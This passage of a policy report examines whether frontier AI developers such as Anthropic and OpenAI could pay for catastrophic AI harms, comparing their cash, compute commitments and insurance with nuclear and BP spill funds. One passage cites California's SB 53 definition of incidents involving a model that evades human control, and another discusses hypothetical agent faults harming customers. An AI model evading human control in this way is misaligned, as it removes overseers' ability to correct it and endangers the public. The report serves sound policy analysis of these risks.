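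An amended prospectus on 2 November added third-quarter accounts. Eastmoney (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reports that Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 September, or $131.9 billion in total. Mowshowitz (2026) had already given a figure of $131 billion on 28 October in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The two amounts are so close that he was probably using an early figure for the end of September.

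The highest figure, from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), also includes a credit line of about $14.8 billion. The credit line is not part of Anthropic's cash, because the company would have to repay anything it borrowed, and lenders often reserve the right to refuse new loans when a borrower's finances worsen sharply.

Anthropic then raised almost as much money in November, before fees, as it had held at the end of June.

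| Money raised at the listing | Amount |
|---|---|
| Shares Anthropic sold to the public | $91.6 billion |
| Shares Anthropic sold privately to seven technology companies | $26.0 billion |
| Total for Anthropic, before fees | $117.6 billion |
| Shares sold by existing shareholders, who kept the money | About $2.0 billion |

These amounts come from Anthropic (2026), whose headline total of $119.5 billion includes sales by existing shareholders. Adding $117.6 billion to the September balance gives $249.5 billion. The figure of about $250 billion is an estimate, not a reported balance, because Anthropic has since paid fees and running costs and received more revenue.

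The seven companies that bought shares privately include Google, Microsoft and the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic has contracts to pay all three for computing capacity or equipment, so some of the $26.0 billion may eventually return to the companies that supplied it.

Anthropic had $20.3 billion in cash at the end of 2025 and added $111.6 billion in the next nine months, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. Its operations generated only $6.6 billion, or 6%, of the increase. Most of the rest came from investors, including rounds of $30 billion in February and $65 billion in May.

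Anthropic reported losses of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, but these losses involved little cash. They came mostly from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares that the lenders would receive became more valuable. Accounting rules treated that increase as a loss, even though Anthropic paid no money for it.

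Its operating result, which excludes this charge, was a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. The loss was mainly due to $5.0 billion of computing capacity bought at short notice, which cost more than capacity under its longer contracts. Matching employees' charitable donations added another $2.0 billion in non-cash costs.

### OpenAI, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta

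OpenAI's cash is much harder to estimate. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 and reportedly received $11 billion in November, but investors may pay in stages, and OpenAI has been spending heavily. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. If that loss were all cash, $20 billion from the November round would cover less than six months at the same rate.

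OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027. Its prospectus should include audited accounts. Until OpenAI publishes it, any estimate of how large a claim the company could pay is partly a guess.

SpaceX raised $86.2 billion when it went public, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). That money was for the whole group, and SpaceX may already have spent part of it on data centres or rockets.

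Alphabet had about $127 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2025, and Meta had about $82 billion, according to their annual results. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that Google and the investment group Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks with more cash than Anthropic at the end of June 2026. Alphabet must therefore still have had more than Anthropic's $122 billion, and Meta less. The November listing may well have put Anthropic, which had about $20 billion at the start of the year, ahead of Alphabet.

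| Company | Valuation | Cash and short-term investments |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | About $3.8 trillion, end of 2025 | About $127 billion, end of 2025 |
| Anthropic | About $2.2 trillion, December 2026 | About $250 billion after the listing (estimate) |
| SpaceX | $1.75 trillion sought in 2026 | $86.2 billion raised at listing, balance uncertain |
| Meta | About $1.7 trillion, end of 2025 | About $82 billion, end of 2025 |
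| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion, November 2026 (reported) | Unknown |

### Capital spending

Four large technology companies expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Capital spending is money spent on things that last for years, such as data centres and computer chips.

| Company | 2026 forecast made in January | 2026 forecast made in October |
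|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

This is nearly three times the level of two years ago, as Chang (2026) also notes in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

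The spending now absorbs most of the cash these companies earn. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending, fell from $209.1 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, partly because it paid a European Commission fine and bought inventory for sales of its own AI chips.

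Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, less than Alphabet spent on an average day in the third quarter. That figure understates Anthropic's costs because the company mostly rents its computing capacity instead of buying it. Computing cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone, almost 12 times its capital spending for the whole half-year.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft build data centres, and Anthropic signs contracts to use them. Adding Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers' capital spending would therefore count some of the same buildings and chips twice.

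Capital spending can understate what the larger companies owe as well. Meta has agreed to invest 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas. Other investors provide the remaining 80%, so it does not appear in Meta's capital spending, but Meta will pay rent on the data centres from 2028 and 2029.

### Anthropic's compute commitments

For a company that rents its computers, non-cancellable commitments are a better measure of spending than capital expenditure. Anthropic's reported commitments rose from $518 billion in late September 2026 to $895.4 billion in early November, partly because of new contracts and partly because the later figure counted more types of contract.

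| Total | Basis | What it covers | Firmly owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Draft prospectus, September | Infrastructure from six partners over a decade | About 80%, or $414 billion |
| $630 billion | October prospectus | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases | 70%, or $441 billion |
| Up to $750 billion | October prospectus | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases | "Much" of the cloud purchases |
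| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz, October | A rounded total | Not stated |
| $895.4 billion | Amended prospectus, November | Purchases and leases, including some signed after September | About $682 billion |

Reuters calculated the $518 billion from the confidential draft. According to Dina, it included $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, about $161.2 billion for equipment leases connected with Broadcom, and up to $84.5 billion for xAI.

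Tully took the $630 billion figure from the public prospectus a month later. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted a wider selection of contracts from the same document and reached a total of up to $750 billion.

The October prospectus left the official total blank, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, so Mowshowitz's $800 billion was probably his own rough sum. The amended prospectus replaced all these estimates with $895.4 billion. Oracle may be one reason for the last increase. Deutscher lists it among the suppliers with contracts worth more than $100 billion each, but Kahn had not named it among the main suppliers a week earlier.

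EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the official $895.4 billion total is for arrangements that Anthropic has a right to end or that will start only if certain conditions are met. Subtracting this leaves the $682 billion in the table. But the official total excludes contracts without fixed prices, which Anthropic expects to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion.

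How much Anthropic is bound to pay under a contract depends heavily on the cancellation terms. One contract with SpaceX costs Anthropic $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, so at any time Anthropic is bound to pay only about $3.75 billion. Under its contract with Google, by contrast, Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than it promised.

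About $69.8 billion of the payments is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic receives computing capacity in return, which it can use to earn revenue, so the commitments are not debt in the ordinary sense. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year at that rate, which is almost as much as the first year's commitments.

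Anthropic also plans to own more equipment. In a project called Anthropic Direct, it will pay for chips and other hardware in data centres that other companies operate. Its purchase commitments rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion in September 2026. Its capital spending may therefore grow quickly from the $482 million of early 2026.

OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments in July 2026, according to a report by The Information that Deutscher cites. It is unclear how much of this OpenAI could cancel. Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations. Its total is larger than Anthropic's, but Alphabet has established businesses to pay for it.

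### Why a high valuation does not pay claims

Valuation, cash, cash flow and capital spending describe different ways in which a company might find money after a disaster.

| Measure | What it helps to estimate | Main weakness after a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | How much the company could raise by selling new shares | The share price may have collapsed |
| Cash | How much it could pay at once | Suppliers and staff also need paying |
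| Cash flow | How much it could pay each year | Customers may leave |
| Capital spending | How much it could free by postponing projects | Contracts may require it to continue |

A company's shares belong to its shareholders, who are not liable for its debts, so victims with a claim against Anthropic could not take its investors' shares. Anthropic can use its valuation to raise money only by selling new shares or by borrowing from lenders who find the valuation reassuring.

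In November, Anthropic sold about 1.42 billion new shares, roughly 8% of the company, for $117.6 billion. If its shares had been trading 55% below the listing price, a drop as large as BP's after its oil spill, the same sale would have raised only $53 billion. Anthropic might not have found buyers, because new investors would have known that their money would go to victims and that the final bill might be much higher.

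An AI company could lose a larger share of its value than BP did. BP's oil was just as useful after the spill, but after a disaster caused by an AI model, customers might stop using the model or a government might prohibit it. Investors also expect years of rapid growth from Anthropic, which they value at $2.2 trillion, or about 32 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If they came to expect slower growth, the share price could fall a great deal before the company had paid any compensation.

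Cash is the best guide to what a developer could pay in the first weeks, while cash flow matters more for a settlement paid over many years, as much of BP's spill bill has been. Anthropic's cash flow is small, at $6.6 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and unreliable, because about 79% of its revenue in that period came from customers who pay for what they use. Kahn reports that many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future business.

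If a disaster halved Anthropic's revenue from its third-quarter rate for one year, the company would receive $34 billion and owe $69.8 billion under its commitments. It would have to use $36 billion of its cash to cover the difference before paying its staff, other costs or any victims.

A company might redirect some of its capital spending. If Alphabet postponed a tenth of its 2026 programme, it would free up about $20 billion, the amount that BP promised its trust. But Alphabet has already signed many of the contracts, so postponing would cost money. Money it has already spent is also hard to recover. About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years and so lose resale value quickly.

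Anthropic has much less equipment to sell, because it rents most of its computing capacity, so it could not raise money as BP did by selling oil fields. Its most valuable assets are probably its models and software. A competitor might pay a great deal for them in normal times, but they might be worth very little if one of the models caused a disaster.

### How commitments and debt reduce what victims could collect

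While a company is still operating, it keeps paying its suppliers, so its commitments may run down its cash before a court decides what it owes victims. Anthropic's commitments through the end of 2030 total $447.5 billion, considerably more than its estimated cash. A lawsuit that began now might well last until then.

A US company in bankruptcy can abandon a contract. The supplier can then claim for its losses, and this claim generally ranks equally with victims' claims. The supplier usually loses less than the full contract price, because it no longer has to provide the service and can try to sell the capacity to someone else.

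The example below assumes that Anthropic enters bankruptcy with $250 billion in cash, no other assets, and only two groups of creditors: victims with $100 billion of claims and suppliers with $682 billion of firm contracts. The creditors share the cash in proportion to the size of their claims.

| Suppliers' loss as a share of the contracts | Suppliers' claims | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 billion |
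| 25% | $170 billion | $93 billion |
| 50% | $341 billion | $57 billion |
| 100% | $682 billion | $32 billion |

The suppliers would almost certainly not lose the full amount, so the last row is an extreme case. In late 2026, when developers were paying extra for capacity at short notice, suppliers could probably have found new customers quickly. But a serious AI disaster might reduce demand for all AI services, including those of Anthropic's competitors. Suppliers' losses would then be largest when victims also had large claims. The example also leaves out any proceeds from selling Anthropic's models, which would improve the result, and bankruptcy costs, which would make it worse.

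Lenders with secured loans would be paid before victims. They can take the assets that back their loans, such as buildings or chips, and other creditors receive only what is left over. Victims also cannot collect the value of leased chips, because the developer does not own them.

A separate company can also do the borrowing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, describes a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Anthropic did not borrow this money, but its lease payments help to repay it. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom might have to pay the lenders and could then try to recover the money from Anthropic, much as a surety does.

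Broadcom's guarantee is larger than any of the accident pools, which shows that a supplier will accept a very large risk on one AI developer when it expects to sell chips in return. But the guarantee protects the lenders who paid for the chips, and people harmed by an AI model could not claim on it.

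## What security and insurance do AI developers have today?

Frontier AI developers have arranged very little money in advance to compensate the public for harm. OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300 million of liability cover, less than the $500 million that private insurers provide for one US nuclear site. There is no public sign that OpenAI or Anthropic has put money in trust for people their models might harm, and the main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union do not require them to. Their suppliers are much better protected. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion, even if it doesn't use their computing capacity.

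### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act do not require AI developers to hold insurance or post a bond. They allow fines, which go to governments rather than victims. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, but its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models.

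California is stricter about self-driving cars. A company that wants to test one on public roads must first show $5 million in insurance, a surety bond or proof that it can insure itself.

In 2020, the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI. In its 2022 proposal on AI liability, the European Commission promised only to consider the idea later, and it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Under new EU product liability rules that apply from 9 December 2026, a person injured by defective software, including AI, can claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless. Developers may therefore face more claims, but they do not have to secure money in advance to pay them.

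In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers for harm from defective products, but it too would not ensure that a developer could pay.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes that frontier companies jointly own a mutual insurer. With their own money at stake, they would have a reason to enforce safety standards on one another.

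### How much insurance developers have

The $300 million figure for OpenAI comes from people familiar with the policy, who spoke to the Financial Times in October 2025. OpenAI arranged the cover through Aon, an insurance broker, and may have bought more since. The reported amount was 0.06% of OpenAI's valuation at the time and is about 0.02% of its valuation in November 2026. It is 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout thought commercial insurers could cover.

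According to CSIS, a large company can buy several billion dollars of cover for a familiar risk such as property damage. The low limit therefore seems specific to AI. Kevin Kalinich, who works on AI risks at Aon, said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover frontier model developers.

Anthropic said in its October 2026 prospectus that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei’s*). Anthropic also thought insurers might lack the expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic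 AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

Companies disclose risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, so Anthropic had a reason to be pessimistic. Its warning is also not an estimate of how much cover insurers could provide. But Kalinich's view supports the warning. Aon earns money by arranging insurance, so he has little reason to understate what clients can buy.

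Anthropic also disclosed that its directors' and officers' insurance was becoming more expensive (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). This insurance mainly covers claims against a company's managers, such as shareholder lawsuits, so it would do little for members of the public harmed by a model.

Developers also limit what they owe their business customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that Anthropic's terms are comparable. If a customer paid $2 million a year and a model's error cost it $50 million, the customer would bear $48 million of the loss. Several developers make an exception for intellectual property and promise to pay if someone sues a customer for infringement. The cap does not bind people who never signed the contract, so an injured member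 of the public could still sue the developer for the full loss.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through a captive, an insurance company that they would own and fund. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some of their risks. A captive can add outside money by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Without reinsurance, it only moves the developer's own money into a subsidiary. Victims might still benefit if insurance regulators stopped the developer from taking the money back, but the total available to pay them would not increase.

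Captives are also growing quickly in the data-centre business, according to *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth in Captive* (Naik, 2026). Those captives cover physical risks to the data centres, not harm that AI models cause to the public.

### Why insurers exclude AI

Insurers set premiums by estimating how often losses will happen and how large they will be. AI's record of losses is short and very mixed. CSIS's examples range from C$812 for a false answer by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and include $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to criminals who used a deepfake. These cases have so little in common that their average would be almost useless for setting a premium.

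Insurers also know little about how their clients use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and found that most answers relied on opinion, not data. Companies that use AI carelessly may be the keenest to buy insurance, and insurers may be unable to tell them from careful ones. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic asked for mandatory checks on AI in November 2026. The results of such checks could help insurers if they were allowed to see them.

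The hardest problem is that one fault could harm thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a given year. It should expect to pay about $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay no more than about $180 million in 99 years out of 100.

Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance each year of a fault that costs every one of them $10 million. The expected cost is still $100 million a year. But the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one, so it needs access to over 50 times as much money. Reinsurance may not solve this, because the same fault could hit the reinsurer's other clients.

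Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused failures of this kind in 2024, disabling computers at many unrelated businesses on the same day.

The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable and found that the technology failed three. CSIS lists two of the failures as the maximum possible loss and the insurer's lack of information, but gives the third as the average loss in one place and the frequency of losses in another.

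### How far cover has shrunk

Most of the evidence concerns businesses that use AI, not the developers. Those businesses' insurance matters to the public. For example, a patient harmed by a hospital's AI system might claim against the hospital first. If the hospital's insurer excludes AI, the patient will depend more on the hospital's own money or the developer's.

By April 2026, US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from business policies, according to a report by The Information that CSIS cites. More than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. A standard AI exclusion for general liability insurance, the policy that covers most businesses against injury and damage claims, became available in January 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a broad exclusion covering "any actual or alleged use" of AI. With that wording, it could refuse a claim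 because someone merely alleged that AI was involved.

An insurer with approval to exclude AI may not have done so. AIG obtained approval but said it had no current plans to use it. Many existing policies predate the widespread use of generative AI and generally still cover it. The approvals are therefore better evidence that cover may shrink at the next renewals than that most businesses have already lost it.

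The Geneva Association also published a table of 14 AI risks and eight types of business insurance. Cover was available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for nine and excluded for 90. These numbers probably exaggerate the problem, because many of the combinations pair a risk with insurance that nobody would expect to cover it even without AI, such as a patent dispute with insurance against employment claims. Cover for bodily injury and property damage, which matters most to the public, was still available in October 2025 under product and general liability policies. The new general liability exclusion could remove some of that cover.

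Some insurers are offering new cover for AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgage applications, after evaluating the tool. Beazley asks clients how they manage AI before it agrees to insure them. The new policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per client, a small fraction of the cover for one US nuclear site. A mortgage tool with one job is also much easier to test than a general-purpose model that millions of people use for different purposes.

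Lack of demand is unlikely to hold back the market for AI insurance. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But the market may grow slowly; insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature.

### What suppliers and landlords receive

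AI companies promise much larger sums to their commercial partners. Anthropic, for example, has promised to spend a minimum amount on Google's computing capacity. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote in a draft of its prospectus, as Dina reports.

By early November 2026, Anthropic had committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for cloud capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It had also committed $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so none of them holds the full amount in advance. The promise to Google therefore resembles a coal company's self-bond, with no posted security or third-party guarantee behind it. But unlike a victim of AI harm, Google does not have to prove that it suffered a loss or that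 Anthropic caused one.

In August 2025, Google agreed to guarantee about $3.2 billion of lease obligations at a data centre in New York State. Fluidstack, a cloud computing company, rents the space from TeraWulf, which owns the site. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google must cover the obligations up to the agreed limit, which protects TeraWulf and its lenders. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. The guarantee is callable cover, and is more than ten times the size of OpenAI's reported liability insurance.

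| Arrangement | Amount | Who is protected | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's minimum spending with Google | At least $121.3 billion | Google | Anthropic spends less than it promised |
| Google's lease guarantee | About $3.2 billion | TeraWulf and its lenders | Fluidstack does not pay |
| OpenAI's liability insurance | Up to $300 million (reported) | OpenAI and people with claims against it | A claim that the policy covers |

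Electricity companies also ask for security. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved special terms for large new data centres served by AEP Ohio. For up to 12 years, each must pay for at least 85% of the power it requests, even if it uses less. It must also prove that it can pay, and it owes a fee if it cancels the project. The terms protect other customers from paying for power lines built for a data centre that never opens.

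Suppliers sometimes take on risk instead of asking for security. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes (promises to pay later) from Anthropic in place of cash rent for chips, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The interest rate is normally 9% a year, but 13% for notes issued during a "Breach Period" under the contract. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter. The arrangement leaves Anthropic with more cash for now, but if the company failed, Broadcom could be another large creditor competing with victims for its assets.

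Commercial partners get these promises because they can refuse to do business without them. Google can decline to reserve chips, and a lender can decline to finance a data centre. People whom an AI model might harm usually have no contract to negotiate with the developer, so only a law could require security for them.

### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic has had to pay one very large claim mostly from its own money. A group of authors sued it in 2024 for using pirated copies of their books. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training AI on the books was lawful but that keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a central library was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before a trial could set the damages. Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement of a US copyright case.

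CSIS reports that Anthropic agreed to pay the settlement from its balance sheet. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for it, so insurers may have paid part of it.

The settlement equalled about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. The company had an operating loss of $8.1 billion that year, so it could not have paid from profits. But it had raised so much from investors that it still held $20.3 billion at the end of the year, and the settlement was 7% of that. CSIS cites reports that Anthropic was considering using investors' money for future settlements as well.

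The case shows that a developer without profits can pay $1.5 billion while investors are eager to fund it, but it is weak evidence about whether one could pay larger claims. Claims Journal reports that damages at trial could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars. An award of $200 billion would have been about ten times Anthropic's cash at the end of 2025 and more than the company's $183 billion valuation when it settled. The plaintiffs may have accepted less partly because they might have been unable to collect a larger judgment, although they also risked losing at trial or on appeal.

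Payment was fairly quick compared with payment after the PG&E and TEPCO disasters. A judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, about two years after the authors sued, and by then more than 91% of the authors and publishers covered had claimed their share. The judge awarded their lawyers just over $101 million, about 7% of the settlement. Some authors and publishers rejected the settlement and are still suing Anthropic separately.

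The dispute also did little damage to Anthropic's business. The company could keep selling Claude, and its valuation roughly doubled to $380 billion within five months of the settlement. PG&E and TEPCO, by contrast, had to raise money for victims after their share prices collapsed.

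## How large is the gap?

The Price-Anderson pool equals about 1% of Anthropic's valuation, and the money in all US nuclear decommissioning trusts equals about 5%. AI developers have arranged so little cover in advance that the bonding gap for a large loss is almost as large as the loss. Anthropic could probably pay for a loss the size of BP's from its cash if it stayed in business. It would be about $250 billion short if one fault cost each of 10 million customers $50,000, and more than $3 trillion short if it had to pay for a cyberattack that the insurance market Lloyd's has modelled.

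### Past assurances beside today's AI companies

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Becomes World’s 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* (2026) gives $1.8 trillion, because it also counts shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to employees.

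The NRC counted $95.5 billion in US decommissioning trusts. That is 5.5% of the lower figure, $1,750 billion, and 78% of the $122 billion in cash that Anthropic held in the middle of 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect combined capital spending of about $730 billion in 2026, the midpoint of Fitzgerald's range. At that rate, they spend $95.5 billion every 48 days (95.5 ÷ 730 × 365).

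Each ratio below is the amount at the top of the column divided by the amount at the start of the row. The table includes BP's total cost for scale, although BP paid it after the event.

| | Decommissioning trusts, $95.5 billion | BP's total cost, $65.8 billion | BP's trust, $20 billion | Price-Anderson pool, $16.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's valuation on 19 November, $1,750 billion | 5.5% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
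| Anthropic's valuation on 4 December, $2,200 billion | 4.3% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| OpenAI's valuation in November, $1,250 billion | 7.6% | 5.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic's cash in June 2026, $122 billion | 78% | 54% | 16% | 13% |
| Anthropic's estimated cash after its listing, $250 billion | 38% | 26% | 8% | 7% |
| Four companies' 2026 capital spending, $730 billion | 48 days | 33 days | 10 days | 8 days |

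BP's ratios are somewhat too low because US consumer prices have risen by roughly half since 2010. In today's money, its trust would be about $30 billion, or 1.7% of Anthropic's first-day valuation instead of 1.1%.

The trusts and the pool are also totals for the whole industry. Among single companies, EDF has a $53 billion fund, equal to 3.0% of Anthropic's first-day valuation, and Constellation Energy could owe the Price-Anderson pool $3.3 billion, or 0.2% of that valuation.

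The industry totals are an even smaller share of the combined value of several AI companies. Kommersant's *После IPO Anthropic занял седьмое место среди самых дорогих компаний мира* (2026) cites Bloomberg values of $3.3 trillion for Alphabet and $1.9 trillion for SpaceX. Together with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, they are worth a little over $10 trillion. The decommissioning trusts equal 0.9% of that, and the Price-Anderson pool 0.16%.

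### How quickly the ratios fell

Two years ago the same trusts were worth more than half of OpenAI.

| Date | OpenAI's valuation | Decommissioning trusts as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $157 billion | 61% |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | 32% |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 19% |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | 11% |
| November 2026 | $1,250 billion | 7.6% |

The table uses the trusts' balance at the end of 2024 throughout. Constellation's trusts grew by about 17% between then and June 2026. If all the others grew at the same rate, US owners now have about $112 billion in their trusts, which is 9% of the valuation that Deutscher reports for OpenAI. Almost all of the fall in the ratio therefore comes from OpenAI's rising valuation.

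For Anthropic the change was larger. The trusts held five times its valuation in early 2024 and hold about 4% of it now.

Capital spending has risen more slowly than valuations. At the 2024 rate, the four largest spenders would have needed 139 days to spend as much as the trusts hold. At the 2026 rate, they would need 48 days. Fitzgerald thinks they may spend $1 trillion in 2027, which would reduce the time to 35 days.

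These ratios could rise again just as quickly. If OpenAI's valuation fell back to its October 2025 level, the trusts would again equal about a fifth of it, although the risk from its models might be no smaller.

### How large an AI-caused loss might be

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the largest loss an AI model could cause. The figures below come from a law, an actual disaster, an illustrative calculation and two economic models. Only the law and the calculation are specifically about AI.

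The smallest figure is the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, which applies to property damaged or lost in a single incident, including intangible property (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. An attack that closed thousands of businesses for a week but destroyed nothing might not reach the threshold, because lost income may not count as lost property. Legislators chose the $1 billion as a dividing line, not as a forecast. The law requires a yearly review of which models and developers it covers, but not of the $1 billion threshold.

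BP's $65.8 billion is the most reliable of the figures because the company actually recorded it. An AI accident would have different costs, so BP's figure is only a guide to how much harm one company's mistake can do.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) estimates the expected yearly cost of a fault that affects every customer of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own. It multiplies the yearly chance of such a fault by the number of customers and the average loss for each. With a 1% chance and an average loss of $50,000, the expected cost is $50 million a year for 100,000 customers, $500 million for 1 million and $5 billion for 10 million.

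Those amounts imply 100,000, 1 million and 10 million customers. In a year when the fault happened, the loss would be 100 times the expected cost: $5 billion, $50 billion or $500 billion. The inputs are illustrative, and a loss of $50,000 per customer may be far too high for ordinary users. The $500 billion figure is still a useful test because it lies between BP's costs and the much larger losses in the economic models.

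Lloyd's (2023) worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model a cyberattack on a major financial payment system. They estimated how much output the world economy would lose over five years, at three levels of severity.

| Severity | Probability | Loss over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion |
| Severe | 0.50% | About $9 trillion (implied by the other figures) |
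| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion |

Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of about $140 billion. Dividing that by the total probability of 3.94% gives Lloyd's headline figure of $3.5 trillion. This is an average, and none of the three versions would cost exactly that much. The mildest version accounts for 84% of the total probability, so if one of them happens, the most likely loss is closer to $2 trillion.

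The probabilities are less certain than they look. Lloyd's describes 3.32% both as the chance over the next five years and as a "1 in 30-year" event, which would mean about 3.3% in each year. If the yearly reading is right, the expected loss over five years is more than four times as large.

Lloyd's also has doubts about its own model. Its paper *Counting the economic cost* notes that global cyberattacks have few historical precedents and calls the scenario an extreme outcome. Payment companies mostly run their own software and share few weaknesses, so an attack on all of them would need to be extremely sophisticated. AI could make such an attack easier, but Lloyd's set these probabilities in 2023 and published no separate estimate for attacks that use AI.

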